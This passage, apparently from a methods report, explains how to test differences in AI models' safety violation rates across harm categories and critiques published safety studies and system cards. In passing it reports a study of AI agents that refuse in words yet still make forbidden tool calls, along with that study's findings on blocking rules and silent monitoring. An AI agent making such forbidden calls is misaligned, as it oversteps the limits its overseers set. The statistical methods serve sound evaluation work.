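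If a report singles out categories in its abstract or conclusions, those claims need correction for multiple comparisons even if the full table does not. Holm's method suits a claim about one named category, and controlling the false discovery rate suits a list of categories for further testing. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2005 that if a report highlights $R$ of $K$ categories and gives each a confidence interval at the level $1 - 0.05R/K$, the expected share of those intervals that miss the true value is at most 5%, provided the estimates are independent and the selection rule is an ordinary one. With 3 of 44 categories highlighted, the level is 99.7%, which makes the intervals about one and a half times as wide as 95% intervals.

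## Data problems that invalidate the omnibus test itself

Every method so far, from the omnibus gate to Holm's correction, relies on accurate standard errors for the individual categories. If those standard errors are too small, the omnibus test is significant too often when no category differs, so the gate loses weak control, which was its only guarantee. Biased measurements and categories chosen after the fact can also cause the gate to lose weak control.

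### Repeated samples from the same prompt

Language models vary their answers, so evaluators often sample several responses to each prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small models on 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, at several randomness settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts on different tries, which is why Larsen recommends repeated sampling. But the other 72% to 82% got the same verdict all 20 times, so for most prompts a second response adds little information.

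The design effect measures how much the variance grows as a result. If $m$ is the number of samples per prompt and $r$ the correlation between the verdicts on two responses to the same prompt, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r$$

Every response counts in full when $r = 0$, but when $r = 1$ the extra responses are copies and the true variance is $m$ times what the analyst assumes.

Suppose two equally safe models each answer 25 prompts in each of 12 categories, 10 times per prompt, and $r$ is 0.75. The design effect is 7.75, so the 250 responses per category are worth about 32 independent ones. If each model gets different prompts and the analyst counts all the responses as independent, the summed chi-squared statistic averages 93 instead of 12. The cut-off is 21.0, so the omnibus test wrongly finds a difference more than 99% of the time.

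| Samples per prompt | Correlation | Design effect | False positives per category | Gate opens under the global null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 22% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 33% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 16% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 28% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 7.75 | 48% | over 99% |

Even a correlation of 0.10 makes the omnibus test useless as a gate. A Bonferroni correction doesn't help either. In the last row of the table, at least one of the 12 categories is significant at the corrected threshold about 99% of the time.

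Sampling more responses per prompt cannot make up for having few prompts. However large $m$ is, the responses to one prompt carry no more information than $1/r$ independent responses, which is 1.33 when $r$ is 0.75.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether AI agents refuse a harmful request in words but carry it out with their tools. They ran each configuration three times and pooled the runs, which they acknowledge makes their standard errors too small. When they repeated the analysis using one random run per configuration, with 100 random seeds, 13 of their 16 significant comparisons remained significant. With three runs, the design effect from repetition cannot exceed 3, so large differences were unlikely to lose significance.

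### When both models answer the same prompts

The calculation changes if the models share their prompts, because a prompt that is hard for both of them cancels out of the comparison. Let $c$ be the correlation, across prompts, between the two models' underlying violation rates. If $r$ is the same for both models, the true variance of the gap is the assumed variance multiplied by

$$(1-r) + m\,r\,(1-c)$$

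With $c = 0$, the factor reduces to the design effect. With $c = 1$, the models have the same weak spots and the factor is $1 - r$, or 0.25 in the example. The omnibus test then practically never rejects under the null, and it also misses real differences. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, warns about this case. Its 2,400 responses, 20 per prompt, were equivalent to only 407 independent ones for comparisons between prompts. The models all answered the same prompts, so applying that design effect to comparisons between models would have shifted the results in the wrong direction.

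Sharing prompts doesn't make the naive test valid, though. With 10 samples and $r = 0.75$, the factor is 1 only if $c$ is 0.9. If two models have the same average rate but fail on somewhat different prompts, with $c = 0.7$, the factor is 2.5 and the 12-category omnibus test rejects 75% of the time.

Whether that is an error depends on the claim. In NIST's terms, the models do differ on this fixed set of prompts but not on similar prompts in general, and readers of a safety report usually care about similar prompts in general.

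### Near-duplicate prompts

Prompts can be near-copies of each other too. Benchmark authors often write several versions of one request or fill a template with different words, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to these families of prompts, with $m$ as the family size. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4.

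In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped prompts with similar meanings and estimated that treating all prompts as independent can overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their experiments used four narrow sets of attack prompts and two small models. HarmBench's standard prompts showed only mild clustering, so the problem is probably smaller there.

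When families of redundant queries differ in size, they can make the confidence interval too narrow by more than a count of duplicates suggests. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, has 200 harm queries, of which 38 are redundant. It concludes that an interval based on 200 independent queries is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{200/162} = 1.11$. That factor would be right if each family counted once, but the average runs over all 200 queries, so a family of 12 counts 12 times. For families of unequal size, the $m$ in the design effect should be $\sum m_i^2 / \sum m_i$, where $m_i$ is the size of family $i$. This is 2.43 for the published family sizes, so if the queries in a family always got the same verdict, the interval would be too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{2.43} = 1.56$.

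### Making the prompt the unit of analysis

The simplest fix is to average by prompt. The analyst replaces the ten verdicts on each prompt with the share that were violations, then compares the models on those shares. If two models answered the same prompts, the analyst takes the difference between their shares on each prompt and tests whether the average difference is zero. Near-duplicate prompts are averaged together as well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one cluster, which in one of its measurements reduces 195 responses to 75 clusters.

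Analysts can also keep the individual responses and use standard errors that account for clustering. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this with a bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters with replacement to estimate how much the result varies. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, the usual minimum for these methods is about 50 clusters, and with 11 to 20 clusters a nominal 5% test has a false positive rate of 8% to 12%. Many harm categories have fewer than 50 prompts.

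For small categories, a permutation test is safer, provided it keeps each model's responses to a prompt together. The analyst can shuffle the model labels across a category or, if the models share prompts, swap them within each prompt. Shuffling individual responses would bring back the original error whenever the models tend to fail on different prompts.

*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) compares models on 480 biomedical prompts that are variations on 24 scenarios, so it permutes whole scenarios and applies Holm's correction to the results. Each of the six domains has 80 prompts but only four scenarios. Swapping two models' results on four scenarios gives 16 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value for a domain is 2/16, or 0.125. An omnibus test over all 24 scenarios could be significant, but no follow-up test of a single domain could be, however large the gap between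 the models.

### Judges whose errors differ by model or category

Most benchmarks use an automated judge, and no judge is perfect. If it made the same mistakes on every model, equally safe models would still look equally safe. Trouble starts when its error rates differ between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the measured violation rate in terms of the true rate $\alpha$:

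$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

TPR is the share of real violations the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless responses it flags. In their example, two models both have a true violation rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But it flags one model's responses more readily, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

When violations are rare, the comparison depends mostly on how often the judge wrongly flags harmless responses. Suppose both models have a true violation rate of 2% in all 12 categories, and the judge catches 90% of violations for both. It wrongly flags 1% of model A's harmless responses and 3% of model B's, perhaps because B's refusals discuss the harmful topic at more length. The measured rates are then 2.8% and 4.7%. The omnibus test wrongly finds a difference between the models about 32% of the time with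 100 prompts per category, and over 99% of the time with 1,000. More data normally protects against chance findings, but here it makes the test more likely to pick up the judge's bias.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but seldom made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model.

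An automated judge's errors can also cluster in particular categories. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses to harmful requests with an attack string added. Half the responses came from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. A human annotator found violation rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, which did not differ significantly (p = 0.66). OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%, a significant difference even after Holm's correction (p = 0.03). It had flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. HarmBench's classifier gave Llama 2 the higher rate, 4.4% against 1.9%, largely because it missed misinformation from Llama 3.

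In a table by category, the first judge's labels would show a false regression in weapons, and the second's would hide failures in misinformation. The human labels come from one person, so they are also open to dispute, but refusals are hard to count as violations under any definition.

Asking the same judge again doesn't remove its bias. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 among ten ratings of the same item, so the ten ratings held as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

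### Why high agreement with humans is not enough

Researchers usually defend a judge by reporting its agreement with human raters on a small sample. Arawjo simulated biased judges and found that high agreement doesn't make ordinary tests on their scores safe. For ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most frequent when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, a range often described as almost perfect. This is probably because a judge with a small constant bias and little random error agrees well with humans, while the lack of noise lets a test detect the bias. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement lowered the risk, but the false positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

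Arawjo also demonstrates the problem on real data, with essay topics in place of harm categories. Students learning English wrote 860 essays on four topics, and trained raters found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47). Six language models then scored the essays, and their average scores showed "substantial agreement" with the raters (weighted kappa = 0.66). An omnibus test on the models' scores gave p = 0.00019, and three of the six follow-up comparisons were significant after Holm's correction.

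All of this came from the judges, which had scored one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 too low. The data would have easily passed the omnibus test, and a researcher relying on it would have reported three false findings. Arawjo picked these topics because their true scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that such an error can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

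The remedy in evalstats is prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023 that uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias. In its simplest form,

$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{judge's rate on all responses} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) on the labelled ones}$$

Suppose the judge flags 47 of 1,000 responses, or 4.7%. People label a random 200 of the responses, reject five of the judge's nine flags in that sample, and find no violations that it missed. The correction is −5/200, or −2.5 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 2.2%. The standard error must include the uncertainty of the correction, which is based on only 200 labels. Refined versions of this method also give the judge's scores less weight when they are less reliable.

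Arawjo's advice comes down to these steps:

1. Tune the judge on separate data, never on the labelled sample.
2. Draw the responses for labelling at random within each condition. If the models share prompts, label the same prompts for every model.
3. Label at least 30 responses per condition.
4. Apply the correction however good the agreement looks.

In the essay example, with 30 labels per topic, the corrected omnibus test gave p = 0.31. Arawjo repeated the labelling with 300 random samples, and the corrected test was significant in 5.0% of them, the expected rate.

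Thirty labels are less likely to be enough in a safety report. Comparing two models in 12 categories takes 720 labels at 30 per model in each category. If the squared correlation between judge and human is 0.4, then by Arawjo's formula, 30 human labels plus 1,000 judged responses give about as much information as 49 human labels. At a violation rate of 2%, 49 responses contain about one violation, far too few to compare two models. Evaluators of rare harms need many more labels, or a scheme that labels a larger share of the flagged responses and weights them accordingly. On pass-or-fail data, Arawjo has so far tested the correction only for t-tests and leaves chi-squared tests to future work.

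### Categories drawn up after seeing the results

Merging categories after seeing the results can invalidate a test even when every response is independent and every verdict is right. Suppose two models are equally safe in 12 equally large categories, and an analyst merges all the categories where model B looks worse into one called "high-risk requests". An ordinary test on the merged category is significant about 47% of the time. Because the report contains only one test, a Bonferroni correction would not change the significance threshold.

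A correction for multiple tests works from a list of comparisons that the analyst could have made. If the list is 12 fixed categories, closed testing can also cover merged categories, because it tests every combination. But no correction can cover categories whose boundaries depend on the results. In the extreme case, an analyst could define a category as the prompts that B failed and A passed. The gap is then 100 percentage points by construction, and the p-value is meaningless because different data would have led to a different category. Splitting a category around a cluster of failures is a milder version of the same problem.

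Software can only partly guard against selective reporting. *evalci* corrects for multiple testing across all the comparisons between models, including those the user would rather not report, but it has no record of categories the user tried and dropped.

Categories defined after the data are collected are less of a problem if they depend only on the wording of the prompts. Larsen's data had no category labels, so Larsen sorted the prompts into 12 categories by keyword. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking prompts. Choosing keywords after the fact could hardly create a gap that size, though it could easily create a small one. Cartagena and Teixeira sensibly correct their 18 planned comparisons and label their results by domain as exploratory.

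### Red-teaming that concentrates on what works

Red-teamers look for failures, so they spend more time where they find them. This works well for discovering problems, but it makes the results a poor measure of how common those problems are.

If a report counts a harmful goal as achieved when any attempt succeeds, the result depends on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% in 20 attempts and 87% in 200. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% with 392 attempts per prompt, and another had a success rate of 31% with one attempt per prompt.

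Counting individual attempts instead does not solve the problem. Suppose a new attack has a 5% chance of success against either of two models. Testers try 20 new attacks on each model, and whenever one succeeds, they try 80 variants of it, which work half the time. By chance, all 20 attacks fail against model A and one succeeds against model B. The totals are 0 of 20 for A and roughly 41 of 100 for B, which gives a p-value below 0.001 even though the models are equally vulnerable.

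Dividing the significance threshold by 12 or 44 would not help, because the correction accounts for chance only under the assumed sampling scheme, and uneven effort violates that scheme. Under Kaur's rule, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial must start again with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over. To compare categories or models, evaluators need several such trials for each, with the same budget of time or attempts.

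### Fixing the plan and confirming on fresh prompts

Evaluators can avoid most of these choices by writing down the categories, the number of prompts and attempts, the judge and the tests before they collect any data. Kaur recommends registering the harm categories and decision rules in advance. The list of possible comparisons is then finite and known, as the corrections require.

An evaluator who finds an unexpected gap in a category can retest that category on fresh prompts. Because the new data played no part in choosing the category, one ordinary test at the 5% level is enough, or Holm's method if there are several candidates. A gap that arose by chance has a 2.5% chance of being significant again in the same direction. With 100 new prompts per version, a real rise from 2% to 20% has about a 98% chance of being confirmed.

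The prompts have to be new, because sampling more responses to the old ones, or to paraphrases of them, would reproduce whatever was peculiar about them. An evaluator with a large benchmark can set half of it aside at the start, as long as all versions of a prompt go into the same half. A red team's discovery also needs retesting. Testers can turn the successful technique into a fixed template, apply it to new requests in every category, and give every model the same number of attempts.

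Fresh prompts don't correct for a biased judge, because it will repeat its mistakes on the new responses. But the confirmation sample is usually much smaller than the original benchmark, so people may be able to label all of it.

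## Checking published comparisons across harm categories

Readers of a published safety comparison usually get a table of rates, perhaps a few test statistics, and some sentences about which models or categories stand out. That is often enough to check the main claims, using five questions:

1. Which null hypothesis did the test address? The equal-categories, equal-models and equal-gaps hypotheses need different tests, and a significant result for one is no evidence against the others.
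2. What was the unit of analysis? It could be a response, a prompt, a family of prompts or a whole category's score.
3. How large was the family? It includes every comparison that could have produced the highlighted claim, even if nobody tested it formally.
4. What followed the gate? Follow-up tests need their own correction in most designs, and they also need the right measure of noise.
5. Does the report describe categories as equal because a test was not significant, or because nobody tested them?

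Readers can often answer the first two questions from the degrees of freedom. In a one-way analysis of variance, F(a, b) means the test compared a + 1 groups using a + b + 1 observations. If a benchmark has thousands of responses and the test has 200 observations, the researchers averaged something before running the test.

### Twenty models, ten domains and no significant pair

In mid-2025, Contreras tested 20 commercial models on ten safety domains, using software that writes prompts from a policy and scores the answers as safe or unsafe. The safety score is the percentage of safe responses, or 100% minus the violation rate. The models' average scores ranged from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R.

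The omnibus test of the models was significant, F(19, 180) = 1.68, p = 0.04, but Tukey's method showed no significant difference between any two models. This mismatch is common. Its explanation here differs from the usual one, which is that the correction for 190 pairs was too strict.

F(19, 180) implies 20 groups and 200 observations, so each observation is one model's score in one domain. The test treats the variation among a model's ten scores as noise. Most of that variation comes from differences between the domains, since nearly every model does well on misinformation and badly on privacy. These differences should not count as noise, because every model faced the same ten domains and the differences cancel out when the models are compared.

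Contreras also tested whether the domains differ, and got F(9, 190) = 37.37. The two published F values are enough to redo the analysis with both factors:

1. For the models, the variation between groups divided by the variation within them is 1.68 × 19 / 180 = 0.177. The models therefore account for 0.177 / 1.177 = 15.06% of the total variation.
2. For the domains, the same ratio is 37.37 × 9 / 190 = 1.770, so the domains account for 63.90%.
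3. Every model has a score in every domain, so these shares do not overlap. The remainder is 21.04%, with 199 − 19 − 9 = 171 degrees of freedom.
4. The corrected test of the models is

$$F = \frac{15.06/19}{21.04/171} = 6.4$$

An F of 6.4 on 19 and 171 degrees of freedom has a p-value far below 0.0001, which is very strong evidence that the models differ.

The follow-up tests change just as much. With the original error term, Tukey's method requires a gap of about 41 percentage points for two models to differ significantly, and the largest gap in the study is 33.8. With the domains removed from the error term, the required gap falls to about 21 points. Roughly 30 of the 190 pairs then differ significantly, including Command R paired with each of the ten highest-scoring models. Even without any correction for multiple comparisons, the original error term would have required a gap of 22 points,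 slightly more than Tukey's method requires with the correct error term.

Contreras attributes the lack of significant pairs to the small sample of ten evaluations per model and expects a larger evaluation set to reveal the differences. More prompts in the same domains would hardly have helped, because the published scores imply that prompt sampling contributes only about 9% of the original error variance. Even with unlimited prompts, Tukey's method would have required a gap of about 39 points for significance. More domains would have helped, but the easiest fix was to include the domain in the analysis.

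### What the same study shows domain by domain

Neither of the published omnibus tests asks whether the models differ within a given domain, which is what someone choosing a model for a particular use would want to know. The published means and standard deviations allow a Pearson chi-squared test of that question. With $n$ prompts, a mean safety score $\bar{p}$ and a standard deviation $s$ between the 20 models, the statistic is

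$$\chi^2 = \frac{19\,s^2}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/n}$$

The denominator is the variance that prompt sampling would produce if all the models had the same true rate.

| Domain | Prompts | Mean safety score | Standard deviation between models | Expected if models were equal | Chi-squared on 19 df |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 22 | 95.7% | 6.7 | 4.3 | 46 |
| Malicious use | 25 | 91.8% | 9.0 | 5.5 | 51 |
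| Hate speech and bias | 22 | 91.1% | 10.1 | 6.1 | 53 |
| Illegal activities | 25 | 84.6% | 14.2 | 7.2 | 73 |
| Self-harm | 22 | 79.5% | 16.3 | 8.6 | 68 |
| Copyright | 22 | 76.6% | 21.0 | 9.0 | 103 |
| Child and animal abuse | 23 | 75.0% | 16.9 | 9.0 | 67 |
| Sexually explicit | 23 | 60.0% | 24.9 | 10.2 | 113 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 20 | 53.8% | 19.5 | 11.1 | 58 |
| Privacy and impersonation | 22 | 24.3% | 11.4 | 9.1 | 30 |

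The 5% cut-off is 30.1, or 38.6 after a Bonferroni correction for ten domains. Nine domains exceed the stricter cut-off, and privacy, at 29.5 before rounding, falls just short of the uncorrected one. For the equal-models test, the ten statistics sum to 661 on 190 degrees of freedom, against a cut-off of about 223, which leaves no doubt that the models differ somewhere.

These figures are approximate. In misinformation, the expected count is only about one unsafe answer per model. The calculation also doesn't account for all the models answering the same prompts, which probably makes it too conservative. Applying Cochran's Q to the individual responses might well reveal a difference in privacy too.

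A significant result in a domain doesn't identify which models differ there, because 20 models form 190 pairs and the gate gives only weak control of the familywise error rate. In privacy, the highest score was 10 safe responses out of 22 and the lowest was 2. Fisher's exact test comparing these two models gives p = 0.016, but that value doesn't account for picking the most extreme of 190 pairs.

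### Checking the text against the table

Contreras writes that models did significantly worse on privacy and impersonation than on every other domain except unqualified professional advice and sexually explicit content. The study's own table of comparisons contradicts both exceptions. The table marks both gaps as significant, with privacy differing from professional advice by 29.4 points (interval 13.2 to 45.6) and from sexually explicit content by 35.7 points (interval 19.5 to 51.9).

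Readers could have caught this without checking all 45 rows. When the groups are the same size, Tukey's method uses one threshold for every pair, which here is 16.2 points. The mean scores of 24.3% and 53.8% differ by 29.5 points, well above that threshold.

Contreras also puts misinformation, malicious use and hate speech in a top tier because they did not differ significantly from one another. But illegal activities and self-harm did not differ significantly from any of those three either, so the tests don't support a boundary between the third and fourth domains. It follows only from the order of the averages. The self-harm result again depends on the error term. Removing the variation between models from that term lowers the threshold for significance from 16.2 to about 13 points. Self-harm, which scored 16.1 points below misinformation, then becomes significantly worse than it, and the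 number of significant pairs of domains rises from 25 to 30.

Even the corrected intervals account only for uncertainty from the sample of 20 models. All the models answered the same 22 privacy prompts and the same 20 prompts about professional advice. If some of the privacy prompts happened to be unusually hard, they lowered every model's score, and testing more models would not reveal this. Suppose the share of models answering safely varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 35 points. The choice of prompts alone would then give the 29.4-point gap a standard error of about 11 points. The gap would be significant as a single planned comparison but not after a correction for 45 pairs.

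The prompts also differed in ways that could affect the ranking of domains. Contreras instructed the prompt generator to produce more challenging requests for sexually explicit content, and manually supplied examples for that domain, hate speech and copyright. An average of 60% on sexually explicit content therefore partly reflects how challenging the prompts were. These differences affect comparisons between domains much more than comparisons between models, since every model got the same prompts.

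Claims about a single cell in the grid are the weakest. Twelve models scored 100% on misinformation, but a model with 22 safe answers out of 22 could still have a true violation rate of up to 15%. None of the six best models gave mostly safe answers on privacy, but the best of them had 10 safe answers out of 22, with a 95% interval of 24% to 68%.

The automated judge agreed with a human rater on 93% of 226 responses. The sample included only about 11 responses per model, with less than one disagreement expected for each model. This is reasonable evidence of the judge's overall accuracy but very little evidence about whether its errors favour some models.

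### A planned family and an unplanned one

Cartagena and Teixeira accounted better for the number of comparisons in their study of AI agents that refuse in text but still make forbidden tool calls. They ran six models under three system prompts (standing instructions given before the user's request): one neutral, one stressing safety and one encouraging tool use. The prompts form three pairs for each model, which gives 18 planned comparisons. They measured the share of runs in which the agent attempted no forbidden tool call.

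They tested all 18 comparisons without an omnibus gate, using a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/18 = 0.0028, which gives strong control of the family-wise error rate if the individual p-values are valid. Sixteen comparisons were significant. The other two compared the neutral prompt with the tool-encouraging one, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.007) and Kimi K2.5 (p = 0.017).

Both of these comparisons would have passed under Holm's method. After the first 16 pass, it compares the next p-value, 0.007, with 0.05/2 = 0.025 and the last, 0.017, with 0.05. All 18 comparisons are therefore significant, with the same guarantee. The p-values themselves are less reliable, because the tests treat repeated runs of a prompt as independent.

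The comparisons between domains are a separate, unplanned family, and Cartagena and Teixeira label them exploratory. With the neutral system prompt, agents avoided forbidden calls in 20% of runs in education and 21% in infrastructure, compared with 56% in employment and 54% in law. The results do not support their claim that no model reverses this order of difficulty. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 38% of infrastructure runs, 26% of finance runs and 16% of pharmaceutical runs, although infrastructure was on average the hardest of the three. Employment and law do have the two highest rates in all six models.

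The reversal for GPT-5.2 is also uncertain, because seven scenarios per domain are too few to rank domains for a single model. Each of its domain rates comes from about 126 runs: seven scenarios in two wordings, with each prompt run nine times. If all the runs were independent, the gap between 38% and 16% would be about four standard errors. If runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.75, the design effect is 7 and the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors.

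### When a claim about every model needs no correction

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software rules that block forbidden tool calls. With the neutral prompt, the rules reduced leaks of personal information in all six models, with every p-value below 0.04. A Bonferroni correction for six tests would require p < 0.0083, so some of these results may not be significant after correction.

The claim that leaks fell in every model needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If even one model had no reduction, the researchers could make this claim only if that model's test gave a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other five tests to be significant too can only lower that chance. Claims that leaks fell in at least one model, or in a model chosen after seeing the results, do need a correction.

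The rule still depends on valid p-values. If three runs of the same prompt have a correlation of only 0.1, accounting for it raises a p-value of 0.04 to about 0.06. But both conditions used the same prompts, so a paired test could lower the p-value again.

The rules had no detectable effect on how often agents attempted forbidden calls. Cartagena and Teixeira report that the largest difference was 4.5 points, that the study could reliably detect only effects of 10 to 13 points, and that a smaller deterrent effect remains possible. They are more definite that silently monitoring an agent does not change its behaviour; the largest difference there was 2.7 points. The study's design supports that claim better than the test does, because the agent receives the same input whether or not the monitor is running.

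### Grades for each hazard

MLCommons reports AILuminate results as grades, both overall and for each hazard category. The top grade requires a violation rate below about 0.1%. The other grades compare a model's violation rate with that of a reference system. "Very good" means less than half the reference rate, "good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times, "fair" means 1.5 to 3 times, and "poor" means more than 3 times.

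A grade is not a significance test, and two models on either side of a grade boundary may be practically identical. Suppose the reference system has a violation rate of 2% in every category, so that "good" ends at 3%. A model with a true rate of 2.5% everywhere should be graded "good" in all 12 categories. With 1,000 prompts per category, it has about a 13% chance of scoring above 3% in any one category, and about an 80% chance of getting at least one "fair". A buyer who rejects models for a single low grade would often reject them because of chance.

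The top grade is also sensitive to chance. If a category allows one violation in 1,000 responses, a model with a true violation rate of 0.3%, three times the limit, will pass about 20% of the time. Readers who want to compare two models in one category need the underlying counts.

### "Comparable" and "mixed" results in system cards

AI developers publish a system card for most major models. The card describes the model's safety tests, and its summaries often compare the model with its predecessor. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model as comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 in evaluations covering Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity. Anthropic also describes Claude Sonnet 5's overall performance as comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

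A non-significant difference does not establish that a new model is comparable to an old one. If each has 2 violations in 100 responses, the observed difference is zero, but the 95% interval for the difference extends about 5 points in each direction, so the new model's true violation rate could be several times the old one's.

The appropriate method is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not meaningfully worse than an old one:

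1. Before testing, choose a margin, meaning the largest increase in the violation rate that would be acceptable.
2. In each category, calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit for the increase.
3. Declare the new model no worse in that category if the limit is below the margin.
4. Declare it no worse overall only if every category passes.

The last step needs no correction for multiple comparisons, for the same reason that the claim about leaks in every model needs none, but it does require large samples. If both models have a true violation rate of 2% and the margin is 1 percentage point, a category needs about 2,400 prompts per model for an 80% chance of passing. For an 80% chance that all 12 categories pass, each needs about 5,500 prompts per model. With a margin of 2 points, these numbers fall to about 600 and 1,400. A category of serious harm might justify a smaller margin, which would require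 many more prompts.

Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with Claude Mythos 5. That description alone would also fit two identical models, because across 12 categories, chance would make some rates rise and others fall more than 99.9% of the time. A mixed result becomes informative when a report names the categories that got worse and gives a confidence interval for each change, corrected for the total number of categories compared.

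Readers also need to check which system the results describe. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A violation rate measured on Mythos in those two areas may therefore be higher than the rate a Fable user would encounter.

### Claims of improvement

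OpenAI makes stronger claims in its summary for GPT-6 Astra, describing the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports no test or interval for this claim, so "significantly" may just mean "much". It also describes a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on another. The two measures are how safely the model handles unsafe requests and how often it needlessly refuses harmless ones. To support this claim, an evaluator would need to show a statistically significant gain on one measure and non-inferiority on the other.

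An improvement in the pooled total can also hide a regression in one category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for challenging prompts, users under 18, agentic tasks, images, jailbreaks and prompt injection. If a summary picks its highlights from all of these, the family of comparisons includes every category in every evaluation, not only those in the evaluation it mentions.

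The family of comparisons also grows over time. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. If a developer tested 12 categories for each of three releases and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 84% without a correction. Correcting within each card is reasonable for decisions about a single release, but someone who searches a year of cards for the category with the worst regression is selecting from all the comparisons in those cards.

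The choice of prompts can also bias a comparison. OpenAI describes its Production Benchmarks, which cover its categories of disallowed content, as representative of challenging examples from real use. If "challenging" means that an older model failed on them, the comparison favours the newer model. In the extreme case, two equally safe models each fail on their own fixed 10% of prompts. On a benchmark built from the older model's failures, the older model would have a violation rate of 100% and the newer model a rate of about 10%. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove this bias, but choosing prompts without reference to either model's answers would.

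OpenAI also notes that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch. A comparison of two models should therefore use figures from the same card rather than from each model's own card.
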